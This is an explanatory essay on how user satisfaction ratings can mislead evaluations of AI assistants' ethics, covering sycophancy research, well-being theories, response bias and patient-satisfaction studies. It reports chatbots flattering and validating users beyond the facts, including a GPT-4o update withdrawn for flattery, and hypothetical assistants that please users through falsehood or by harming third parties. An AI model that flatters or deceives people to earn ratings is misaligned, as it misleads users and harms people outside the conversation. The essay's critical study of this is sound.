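# When user satisfaction scores mislead evaluations of an AI's ethical behavior

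## What satisfaction scores are and what they are taken to show

A satisfaction score is any rating that users give an AI system or one of its responses, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or an answer to a survey question. Companies that build AI assistants routinely collect these scores, and they and outside evaluators often cite high ones as a sign that a system treats people well. A mechanic whose customers keep leaving happy is probably a decent mechanic, but it is less clear how far the same reasoning holds for an assistant that people consult about their health, money and families. Researchers have gathered relevant evidence in medicine and on recommender systems and chatbots.

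Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she called her sister hopeless with money in front of guests, and that her sister went home and has not called since. The chatbot replies that she was right to speak honestly. She feels better and clicks the thumbs-up, and the developer records a positive rating without hearing from the sister.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or good advice support. The other was not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its replies higher and trusted it more, but were less willing afterward to apologize or otherwise mend things. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng,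 Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. High ratings like these do reflect something real, but it is hard to work out what.

### The kinds of score and who supplies them

The simplest satisfaction score is a rating on a scale. The software company SAP asks users of its business applications to rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale from "Very dissatisfied" to "Very satisfied", and lets them add a comment. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compares the ratings with the comments and finds that 22% of those who left a negative comment still reported being satisfied. The average rating can therefore be good even when users have specific complaints. Researchers can also ask users to rate each reply separately. *Personalized Turn-Level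 User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 replies that 90 users scored from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study, and counts a 4 or a 5 as satisfied.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a coarser measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the thumbs ratings users gave Anthropic's assistant Claude in late 2024 were positive (75.7% in October and 73.4% in November). It also cautions that the people who leave ratings are self-selected, and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones.

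Some surveys record even less. Anthropic says in its documentation that when users of its coding tool answer the survey question "How is Claude doing this session?", the company records the rating but none of the conversation. This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody can check later what the assistant did in the session being rated.

A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two responses. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for one of the answers. Such votes rank models well enough, but they don't measure how good either answer is on its own. If both answers flatter the woman about her sister, one of them still wins. The person choosing also may not be the person who wanted help, since developers pay raters to compare responses. Raters can stand in for users when giving ordinary scores too. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), they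 read someone else's conversation and follow the instruction to "Imagine you are the user who had this conversation".

For the last kind of score, a language model reads the conversation and estimates how satisfied the user was, without any human rating. The rubric in *BoRP* (2026) gives 5 for strong praise such as "Awesome", 4 if the user carries on in a way that implies acceptance, 3 for a neutral reception, 2 for visible friction and 1 for insults or total rejection. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) also has a model assign scores from 1 to 5, and treats thanks in the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction and a correction as a sign of failure.

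These estimates are cheap to produce, but so far they match users' actual scores only loosely. Wang and colleagues compared several with the scores users gave. General-purpose AI judges reached correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Their own evaluator, which had access to each user's past ratings, reached 0.36. These results favor asking users directly, because people want different things (a short recommendation pleases one and disappoints another) and a judge without information about the user misses most of those differences.

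### Satisfaction, engagement and being served well

Engagement is what users do with a system, such as clicking, staying and coming back, rather than what they say about it. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) measures satisfaction and engagement separately, using an estimated satisfaction score from -100 to 100 and a count of the words the user typed. The *BoRP* rubric treats engagement as a sign of satisfaction when it awards a 4 for a related follow-up question. There is some reason to doubt that inference. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which sorted users' reactions to the replies of 20 models, reports that users mostly extended the conversation whether or not their reaction was favorable. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) offers similar evidence from AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show with their results. Fixed rules for inferring satisfaction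 from behavior predicted users' reported satisfaction less well than the paper's own method did. If the woman returns to the chatbot five evenings in a row to talk about her sister, it could be because she is delighted with it or because she is stuck.

Her rating and return visits don't show whether the chatbot served her well. An assistant serves a user well when it leaves them better off, by the user's own informed standards or by a defensible outside standard, whether or not the user notices. Here that depends partly on whether the sisters are speaking a month later and whether she would still endorse the advice after hearing the other side. Researchers can measure such things. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, a team from the MIT Media Lab working with OpenAI tracked loneliness, contact with real people and emotional dependence on the chatbot, none of which a star rating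 measures.

Ethical behavior is also a separate matter, because it concerns how the assistant acts toward everyone its answer affects. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) lists user satisfaction, mental health outcomes and adherence to ethical standards as three metrics that researchers use. Its advice on raising satisfaction shows why they are worth keeping separate. The advice includes clinically sound content, which ought to help patients, but also small talk, humor and an attractive interface, which could raise the score of a chatbot that helped nobody.

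### Three accounts of a person's good

Whether someone is better off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of this into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes in detail. The division goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, but the three families are enough for judging what a rating is worth.

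Hedonism holds that a person's good is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Ratings fit this theory best, since nobody is better placed than the woman to report how the reply made her feel. But she reports on one moment, and a hedonist counts pleasure and pain over a whole life. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, counted a pleasure's duration as well as its intensity, so a year without her sister could outweigh ten minutes of relief.

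Many people also doubt that feelings are all that matters, usually because of a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. A user would presumably give the machine the top satisfaction score. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things and not merely seem to do them. The Encyclopedia's entry warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case, but the case explains the appeal of the next family of theories.

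Desire theories say that a person's good consists in getting what they want. Economists came to favor them because choices are easier to observe than pleasures, and pairwise preference votes rest on much the same reasoning. If the woman's good depended only on her current wants, her thumbs-up would be close to conclusive. Most defenders of the view do not rely on current wants alone, because people can want things out of ignorance. The standard example is an orphan, trained as a monk from the earliest age, who is offered work as a cook or gardener outside the monastery. He chooses to stay, having no conception of the alternatives. He might rate monastic life very highly even if he would have been happier as a gardener. Informed desire theories therefore define a person's good by what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The woman does not know how the evening looked to her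 sister, so her rating does not reflect fully informed desires.

On objective list theories, certain things, typically including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A rating is only indirect evidence about these goods, and a reply that cost the woman a close relationship would have harmed her even if she rated it highly. Critics call such theories elitist. One response is a hybrid view, on which the items on the list benefit people only when they also enjoy or want them. On this view, a low rating is evidence that something has gone wrong, but an evaluator who sees a high rating still has to establish that the reply gave the user something on the list.

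None of this justifies a chatbot overruling its users. As the Encyclopedia's entry points out, someone can hold a demanding view of well-being and still oppose any interference with how people run their own lives. An evaluator can likewise conclude that the reply served the woman badly without wanting the chatbot to lecture her.

### Adaptive preferences and credence goods

Someone might sincerely approve of poor treatment for two well-studied reasons. One is that they have low expectations. Adaptive preferences are preferences that people form by scaling their desires to what seems available. The standard example is the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) uses the fox to argue against a simple utilitarianism. If all that matters is whether wants are satisfied, the fox loses nothing by being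 kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. Yet he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he could not have them. Similarly, a user who has learned to expect little from any adviser may give full marks to an AI that does very little for them.

Dismissing such ratings outright would be hasty. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few commentators are willing to discount adaptive preferences altogether, and *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational. Its test is the person's own appraisal of the preference. An evaluator could ask users for that appraisal directly, but a star rating does not include it.

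The other reason is that the service may be a credence good, which is one whose quality the customer cannot judge even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) illustrates it with a mechanic who replaces a car's whole engine when it only needed an adjustment. The customer is pleased because the car runs, but he cannot tell that he paid for a repair he did not need. He would have known that the repair had failed if the car still did not start, so a complaint from him would be more informative about the mechanic's work than his praise is.

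People ask chatbots many questions whose answers they can't judge. Someone who asks for a recipe can judge it when they eat the meal. But someone who asks whether a lump is worth showing to a doctor, or whether a contract is safe to sign, often asks because they can't judge the answer, and they still can't an hour later.

### Honesty and people who do not rate

Even a perfect measure of how well an assistant served its users would leave part of its conduct unexamined. In one of the prompts that Cheng and colleagues used to test models, a user considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work and submitting it. A chatbot that helped with the forgery might leave the user better off by their own informed standards, if nobody found out and the user was still glad a year later. The measure would not cover the effect on the supervisor, who is a third party, meaning someone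 the interaction affects but who takes no part in it and does not rate it.

Forging a signature is wrong mainly because of what it does to the people who rely on it. This holds even if, as a follower of Aristotle could reply, virtue is part of a good life and the forger has therefore harmed himself. What is good for a person and what is morally good are different ideas, even if they turn out to coincide. If well-being is the only thing that matters, as some philosophers hold, then everyone's well-being counts, including the supervisor's and the sister's.

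Honesty raises a similar problem within the conversation. A chatbot might tell an amateur novelist that his weak manuscript is wonderful. If he never shows it to anyone and enjoys the compliment for years, a hedonist would struggle to say how this harmed him, but the chatbot has still told him something false. A theory of what is good for the user doesn't settle whether an assistant may deceive people for their own pleasure, because that question is about how the assistant ought to behave.

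### What developers do with ratings

Developers use ratings to train models, to choose which model to release and to tell the public how good their systems are. As an example of training, *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns on the job from its users' reactions. One call to another model discards reactions that aren't clear verdicts on the result, such as sarcasm, silence and thanks for mere effort. A second call scores the attempt at 100, 80, 20 or 0. This process checks whether the user was pleased but not whether the user should have been, so a message such as "Exactly, I was right" would probably earn the chatbot in the quarrel a high score.

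Wang and colleagues offer their evaluator as a way to screen candidate models by estimated satisfaction before recruiting users, though they say it does not replace human evaluation. Real users' reactions have also influenced release decisions. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after favorable user tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

In publicity, user satisfaction can be presented as quality. OpenAI's 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT described requests for information or advice as "having higher quality" than other messages, based on users' own feedback and on a classifier, a program that estimates from the conversation how satisfied the user was. National Review quoted the passage. "Quality" there means that users were pleased, or seemed to be. The classifier evidence is also weak. A commentary on the paper, the Thoughtful Technologist's *How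 People Use ChatGPT*, notes that when people labeled a sample of conversations for interaction quality, their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

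## Checking whether a score can support an ethical claim

### What users know better than anyone else

The best argument for satisfaction scores is that users know what they wanted, while outsiders have to guess. A man who asks an assistant for a dinner he can cook in ten minutes may be feeding a toddler who eats only pasta, without saying so. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, make this argument for their own data, which are votes cast by the people who wrote the questions in a branch of Chatbot Arena for AI systems with web search. The researchers then had three experts judge 100 samples. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the users weren't voting at random, but replacing their votes with the experts' would have reversed about a third of them.

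The gap can be wider than that. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. When outside annotators scored 100 conversations, their scores correlated at 0.70 with each other's but at only 0.24 with the users' ratings. The paper attributes this to the difference between having a conversation and reading one afterward, though the users may also have rated carelessly. If the paper is right, careful outsiders can agree with each other and still miss what mattered to the user.

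Outside judges can also be paternalistic. A reviewer who thinks nobody should leave a steady job to paint will mark down an assistant for helping a user plan to do so, even if the user had thought about it for years and could afford it. A satisfaction score at least reflects the view of the person whose life is affected.

Complaints are useful too, because they often point to real faults. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI collected reports of false answers through ChatGPT's feedback buttons and used them, along with other data, to make GPT-4 invent things less often than GPT-3.5 did. Ratings are informative outside AI as well. On the ride-sharing platform in *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), drivers with higher ratings later received warmer written reviews under every rating scale the platform tried.

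An evaluator shouldn't dismiss these arguments, but they mostly concern the user's aims and the faults a user can notice. The would-be painter can judge better than anyone whether painting is worth a pay cut, but he may not know whether the assistant got the tax rules right.

### A simple model of a rating

Suppose that a rating R has two parts: v, the benefit the user can see when rating, and p, the pleasantness of the exchange, including any flattery. An evaluator with an ethical question cares about Q, the quality of the outcome. Q includes v but not p. It also includes h, the effects on the user that the user cannot see yet, and e, the effects on other people.

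R = v + p

Q = v + h + e

Here are two invented advice assistants, scored in arbitrary units:

| | v | p | h | e | Rating R | Outcome Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| System B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

System A gets the higher rating but does more harm than good. Both systems give the same visible help, so A rates higher only because it has one more point of pleasantness.

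A hedonist could object that pleasantness is good for the user and belongs in Q. Adding it raises A's outcome to 1 and B's to 3, so B's is still better. A's would be better only if its hidden harms and its harms to others totaled less than 1 instead of 3.

Under the model, ratings are good evidence when two versions are equally pleasant and have the same effects on other people and on the user's future. Only v then differs between the versions, so the ratings rank them correctly. This is roughly the situation when a developer fixes a bug that made the assistant lose its place in a recipe. Making an assistant more agreeable is different, because agreement raises p but can lower h and e.

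The model leaves out a good deal. It has no term for duties of honesty, so a lie that pleases the user and hurts nobody raises R, leaves Q alone and looks harmless. It adds up effects on different people, which means that a large enough benefit to the user can cancel an injury to someone else, and many moral views reject that. It also assumes that users read v correctly. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant at Google, point out that a correct reply can frustrate a programmer who does not understand it, and that a plausible but subtly wrong one can satisfy. And nobody can measure all four quantities in practice. The model is mainly a guide to what an evaluator should ask before resting an ethical claim on a score:

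1. What exactly is the claim?
2. Could users see the quality in question when they rated?
3. Does pleasantness move the score by itself?
4. Who did not answer?
5. Who else did the system affect?
6. Could the average hide rare but serious harm?

The order saves work. There is no point in surveying more users about something that none of them could see.

### The claim, and what users could see

The claim "Our high ratings show that the assistant treats people well" is too vague to check. It could mean that users enjoyed their conversations, that the assistant left them better off, or that it behaved acceptably toward everyone involved. A satisfaction score can support the first meaning fairly directly. A checkable claim specifies the people, the benefit, the period and the comparison. One example is that people who ask version B about a contract are less likely than those who ask version A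 to sign something they regret within six months. Testing that claim requires more than a thumbs-up given seconds after the reply.

The next step is to work out when a user could have noticed the quality the claim is about. Users can tell at once whether a reply is clear or rude. They learn whether code runs when they try it, and whether a savings plan was sensible perhaps twenty years later. For credence goods, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note, people often cannot judge the quality even after waiting. The design of the feedback buttons also matters. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who surveyed ChatGPT users in 2023, found that the interface did not let people change a rating after submitting it, so someone who learned a week later that an answer was wrong could not take back the thumbs-up.

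Citations make a good test case because an answer full of links looks well supported even when it isn't. Miroyan and colleagues used an automated process to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with users' votes. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, where zero would mean no association. These are correlations, but they suggest that users favored answers with citations and hardly distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones. The votes would be poor evidence of accuracy, even though users could have followed the links.

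Expert raters may respond differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. Extra citations slightly hurt an answer, with an increase of one standard deviation lowering its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, although the researchers did like a variety of sources. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, annotators penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Such a mismatch is visible on the page, so the result does not prove that anyone read the sources. The questions and raters also differed from those in Search Arena. Even so, anyone who cites a score as evidence of accuracy should say who gave it and what information they had.

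### Whether pleasantness moves the score

Hospitals are a well-known example of how pleasantness affects satisfaction scores. The sociologist Cristobal Young and Xinxiang Chen studied about 3,000 US hospitals. Quiet rooms affected patient satisfaction more than medical quality did, according to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Patients as Consumers in the Market for Medicine* (2020). Communication with nurses affected satisfaction far more than a hospital's death rate did. Young told Medical Xpress (2020) that "there's very little awareness that these are essentially Yelp reviews."

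It's reasonable for patients to value a quiet room, which helps them sleep after an operation. But few of them know their hospital's death rate, and patients who die don't fill in surveys, so satisfaction scores are poor evidence of good surgery.

Length may play a similar role in AI answers. Longer answers won more votes in Search Arena, and the coefficient for length (0.334) was larger than the one for the number of citations (0.209). The length coefficient fell by more than half on simple factual questions, where people presumably want only the fact. Length made no detectable difference among the researchers whose votes Hou and colleagues analyzed. These figures can't separate v from p, because a longer answer may both help more and look more impressive.

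An experiment can separate the effect of tone from the effect of the advice. The evaluator takes a set of replies, rewrites each in a warmer tone without changing the advice, and randomly assigns users to one wording or the other. Any difference in the average rating then comes from tone. Suppose warmth alone raises the average rating by 0.3 stars, and version A is warmer than version B and leads it by 0.2 stars. The lead gives no reason to think A's advice is better, and it may well be worse. The same design works for length, provided the longer replies add no information.

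### Who did not answer

Most users never rate anything. At Google, Nam and colleagues found thumbs ratings on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns of conversation, or 0.6%. Surveys get higher response rates, though often not by much. *Evidence of non-response bias in the Press-Ganey patient satisfaction survey* (Tyser, Abtahi and colleagues, 2016) reports that 16.5% of 16,779 orthopedic outpatients at one US center completed the survey. A low response rate is a problem when the people who answer differ from those who don't. The evidence suggests that they often do, and in more than one direction.

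The most detailed evidence that satisfied people are more likely to answer surveys comes from Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland*. The hospitals contacted 350,972 patients, and 47.3% replied. Surveys with higher average satisfaction also had higher response rates (a correlation of 0.61). The researchers estimated which individual chances of replying would best reproduce those response rates: about 20% for patients with middling satisfaction, only slightly higher for the least satisfied, and about 70% for the most satisfied.

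A satisfaction score can be too high when satisfied patients are more likely to reply. If a survey went to 100 delighted patients and 100 lukewarm ones, about 70 of the delighted patients and about 20 of the lukewarm ones would reply. Delighted patients would then make up 78% of the replies, although they are only half of the patients surveyed.

Perneger and colleagues also found that the bias was largest for the hospitals with the lowest scores, which made the worst hospitals look closer to the best than they were. The ranking of hospitals barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between observed and corrected averages. This suggests that uncorrected scores can still be used for ranking, but the result depends on the researchers' assumption that satisfaction affected response rates in the same way at every hospital. The same assumption could fail for two versions of an assistant if, for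 example, one version's charm makes people more likely to rate it.

Thumbs ratings of AI systems can instead be biased downward. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where only 34% of the feedback was favorable but the corrected estimate of quality was 83%, because users with a problem were much more likely to click. Claude's thumbs ratings were about three-quarters positive in late 2024, so unhappy users don't dominate the feedback everywhere. An evaluator has to find out the direction of the bias for each system.

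One common correction is to reweight the ratings by topic. Suppose 90% of conversations concern cooking and 10% concern billing, but half of all ratings come from billing conversations. If approval is 90% for cooking and 30% for billing, the raw average is 60%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30, or 84%.

This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to rate. If angry billing customers rate more often than contented ones, the 30% is too low. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this problem, using an AI model's quality scores as the truth. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method, which also used rough knowledge of how often people leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, was off by 4 to 13. The Bayesian versions without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33, only slightly better than the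 raw average.

Non-response is sometimes a smaller problem than a low response rate suggests. *Effects of perceptions of care, medical advice, and hospital quality*, a study of knee replacement patients with a return rate of only 12%, cites earlier research in which the people who didn't reply tended to be older and sicker but hardly changed the overall result. Evaluators can check this directly by following up with a random sample of users who didn't respond. Perneger and colleagues mention evidence that patients who reply only after a reminder report lower satisfaction than those who reply immediately. Some users may not have seen the feedback button. Among the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was that they did not know about them.

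Morandi and Viswanathan define a good reply as one that a human would rate satisfactory, so even a perfect correction with their method would estimate what R would be if everyone answered, not Q.

### Scores crowded at the top of the scale

Ratings often bunch near the maximum, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. On each of the five questions in the Swiss surveys, more than half of the patients who replied gave 10 out of 10. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites examples from online platforms, where almost 95% of Airbnb hosts average between 4.5 and 5 stars, and average ratings on the freelancing site oDesk rose by a whole star in seven years. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 95% of rated visits received five stars.

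If nearly everyone gives full marks to an adequate assistant, an excellent one has no room to score higher, so the scores hide the difference between them. On the ride-sharing platform, a two-level rating explained only 0.5% of the variation in how favorable a driver's next ten written reviews were. That figure is low partly because the reviews are noisy, but the rating scale clearly contributed too.

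Politeness probably explains some of the crowding at the top of the scale. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer asked people about a chatbot they had just used. They gave many perfect 5s when asked for a number, but the ratings derived from their interview answers were more spread out and included many 1s and 2s.

Incentives can make the top of the scale even less informative. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models a market that pays a bonus only to sellers who display five stars. Sellers with lower honest ratings then find ways to reach 5.0 and fill that group. Under some conditions, the sellers still showing 4.9 are better on average than those showing 5.0. The result is theoretical, but a team whose bonus depends on its assistant's average rating would have a similar incentive to inflate it.

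Better wording can spread ratings out. In a randomized trial on an online labor market, scales with demanding phrases such as "the best I have ever hired" substantially reduced rating inflation. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found no general drift back toward the top of the scale during the test, although clients who hired very often became more generous, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. An evaluator can easily adopt this wording to measure satisfaction more finely, but users still can't report what they couldn't see.

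### People outside the conversation

A landlord asks an assistant to write an advertisement for a flat without mentioning the damp. The assistant does this well, the landlord gives it a thumbs-up, and a tenant with asthma moves in and becomes ill. In the model, the tenant's illness is part of e, which has no effect on R. An assistant that insisted on mentioning the damp would behave better but would probably get a lower rating.

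Feedback buttons exclude the tenant by design because, as Cooper and Zafiroglu note, a person has to prompt ChatGPT before the interface accepts their feedback. Users could raise concerns on behalf of third parties, but they seldom seem to. Among the 152 survey respondents who had written comments to OpenAI, a social or ethical concern was the least common main motive of those listed, well behind wanting to contribute to AI development or to report a bug. The respondents were early users and not a representative sample, but I know of no reason to expect landlords to raise such concerns more often.

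An evaluator can read a sample of conversations and count how many could affect someone other than the user. If the assistant explains spreadsheet formulas, the number may be close to zero, and the lack of third parties' views hardly weakens the score. Most conversations with an assistant that advises on family quarrels will affect other people, so the evaluator needs evidence from a source other than the user.

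### Rare harm and the size of the sample

Suppose a new version of an assistant seriously harms one user in 1,000, and these users realize it, so their approval falls from 80% to zero while everyone else's stays at 80%. With a million users, 1,000 people are seriously harmed, but average approval falls by only 0.08 percentage points (0.001 × 80), to 79.92%.

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of ratings that each version needs for an evaluator to detect such a drop:

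n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the approval rate and d is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The 16 is rounded and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% significance test. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.0008, the top of the fraction is 2.56 and the bottom is 0.00000064, so n is 4 million ratings per version. If users rate 0.6% of replies, as at Google, collecting them would take about 670 million replies per version.

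Samples of realistic size can detect only much more common harm. *Who's in Charge?* draws on 42,857 Claude ratings for each month it examines. With that many ratings per version, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.8 percentage points, so roughly one user in 100 would have to be harmed and withdraw their approval. Harm is also harder to detect when the harmed users are less upset. If their approval falls only to 40%, the score drops half as much, and the evaluator needs 16 million ratings per version instead of 4 million.

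Harm is much easier to detect when evaluators know where to look. Suppose that all of it occurs in the 1% of conversations about medication. If one in ten of those users is harmed and approval in that group falls by 8 points, 400 ratings from the group per version are enough to detect the drop. An evaluator who breaks the scores down by topic might therefore find a problem in a week that the overall average would never reveal. But someone has to think of medication beforehand, because a search through hundreds of topics will turn up some large drops by chance.

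All of this assumes that harmed users are unhappy. If they are as pleased as everyone else, d is zero and no sample is large enough to detect the harm. If the harmful replies are also the flattering ones, approval may rise, and a larger sample will then make the evaluator more confident that the worse version is better. To find that kind of harm, evaluators have to examine the conversations themselves, as researchers have done to estimate the rate of harmful ones, or find out what happened to the users afterward.

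## Do satisfied patients have better outcomes?

Medical researchers can compare satisfaction scores with later deaths, using large patient surveys and official death records. In a national US survey, the patients who were most satisfied with their doctors were more likely to die over the next few years. But emergency patients whom an ambulance happened to take to a hospital with higher patient scores were less likely to die within a year. Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict, because the first compares individual patients and the second compares hospitals. This difference matters when ratings are used as evidence.

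### The finding that satisfied patients die sooner

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used data from a survey that follows a representative sample of Americans for two years. In the first year, 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor answered five questions. Four were about how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. For the fifth, they rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into one score and divided the patients into four groups, from least to most satisfied.

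In the second year, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They also had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. The researchers used death records to follow 36,428 of the patients for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. The most satisfied patients had a hazard ratio for death of 1.26 compared with the least satisfied.

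A hazard is the death rate among people still alive, and a hazard ratio compares that rate in two groups. About 10 in every 1,000 patients in this study died each year. If the rate was 9 per 1,000 among the least satisfied patients, a hazard ratio of 1.26 would make it about 11 per 1,000 among similar patients who were most satisfied. About two extra deaths a year per 1,000 people sounds less dramatic than "26% more", but it would add up to a lot of deaths in a country the size of the US.

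The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.05 to 1.53, so even if chance were the only source of error, the true difference could plausibly be as small as 5% or as large as 53%. The two middle groups had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, so the death rate did not climb steadily with satisfaction. A steady climb would have made a causal explanation more convincing.

Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors might be pleasing patients with unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which did harm. A later study, *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, found that doctors whose patients received more low-value care did not get better ratings, which is evidence against this possibility.

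### Deaths that care could not have prevented

Illness could also explain the result through confounding, where a third factor affects both satisfaction and mortality. Seriously ill people may get more of their doctors' time, rate those doctors highly and then die of the illness. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding patients who reported poor health or had three or more chronic diseases. If those patients had been responsible for the link, the hazard ratio should have fallen, but it rose to 1.44.

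Hays (2015) was not persuaded and listed five objections in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, a talk at UCLA. Two were that illness the survey did not measure could still explain the link and that the effect was implausibly large. Hays also pointed out that more than half of the most satisfied patients reported worse experiences a year later, so a single survey is a poor guide to several years of care.

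His evidence came from Xu, Buta and colleagues' *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (2015), a paper he had co-written that reanalyzed the same survey. It separated deaths that medical care could have prevented from deaths that it could not, such as those from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths were preventable. The link with satisfaction was statistically significant for the other deaths but not for the preventable ones, so the doctors' care does not seem to explain it.

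The estimates themselves are less reassuring:

| Type of death | Deaths (approx.) | Hazard ratio, most vs. least satisfied | p-value | 95% interval (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not preventable by care | 1,017 | 1.26 | 0.03 | 1.02 to 1.55 |
| Preventable by care | 270 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.82 to 1.85 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were really none, and the intervals follow from the p-values. The two hazard ratios are almost the same, but the second is less certain because it is based on about a quarter as many deaths. Precision improves with the square root of the number of deaths, so the uncertainty should roughly double, and it does. The second result is not significant because few people died of preventable causes, so it doesn't show that the link was absent.

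The reanalysis does weaken the idea that pleasing patients leads to more deaths, but for a different reason. If bad care explained the link between satisfaction and death, the link should be stronger for deaths that care can prevent than for deaths it can't. It was equally strong for both, which suggests that something about the patients produces it. This argument has a gap, because treatment can hasten a death it could not have prevented, as when a needless operation kills someone with an incurable cancer.

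Two other results in Hays's slides also suggest that the care itself was not to blame for the deaths. Patients in the most satisfied quarter in both years had a hazard ratio of only 1.09 compared with those in the least satisfied quarter both times, a difference that chance could easily explain. If satisfying care were dangerous, longer exposure to it should have raised the risk more. Of the five survey questions, only the one about spending enough time with the patient had a significant link with death (hazard ratio 1.17), and doctors presumably spend more time with people who are very ill. The 0-to-10 rating, which most resembles a star rating, had a hazard ratio of 1.10, which was not significant.

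### How adjustment can reveal a link or create one

Members of the original team studied the question again with more data. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) covers 92,952 patients, 907 of whom died during the two-year survey. The shorter period partly answers the objection that people's experiences change.

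The researchers adjusted the comparison in stages. Adjusting for age, for example, means estimating how the death rates would compare if satisfied and dissatisfied patients were equally old. This matters because older people tend to be more satisfied and are also more likely to die. After the first stage, which adjusted for age, sex, income and similar facts, the most satisfied quarter had an odds ratio for death of 0.91 (interval 0.73 to 1.14), so there was no clear link. An odds ratio can be read much like a hazard ratio here, because only about 1% of the patients died. When the researchers added patients' reports of their own health, the odds ratio rose to 1.57 (interval 1.25 to 1.98). It was 1.59 after they also added smoking, chronic diseases and use of health care.

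It may seem odd that adjustment could produce a link where there was none before. Some invented numbers show how it happens:

| | Less satisfied patients | More satisfied patients |
|---|---|---|
| In good health | 5 of 500 died (1.0%) | 12 of 800 died (1.5%) |
| In poor health | 20 of 500 died (4.0%) | 12 of 200 died (6.0%) |
| All | 25 of 1,000 died (2.5%) | 24 of 1,000 died (2.4%) |

Overall, the two groups die at about the same rate. But among patients in equally good or equally poor health, the more satisfied ones die 1.5 times as often. The overall rates don't show this difference because more of the satisfied patients are healthy. Jerant and colleagues interpret their result this way. Critics had said the first study adjusted too little for illness, but in the new study, adjusting for health revealed the link instead of removing it.

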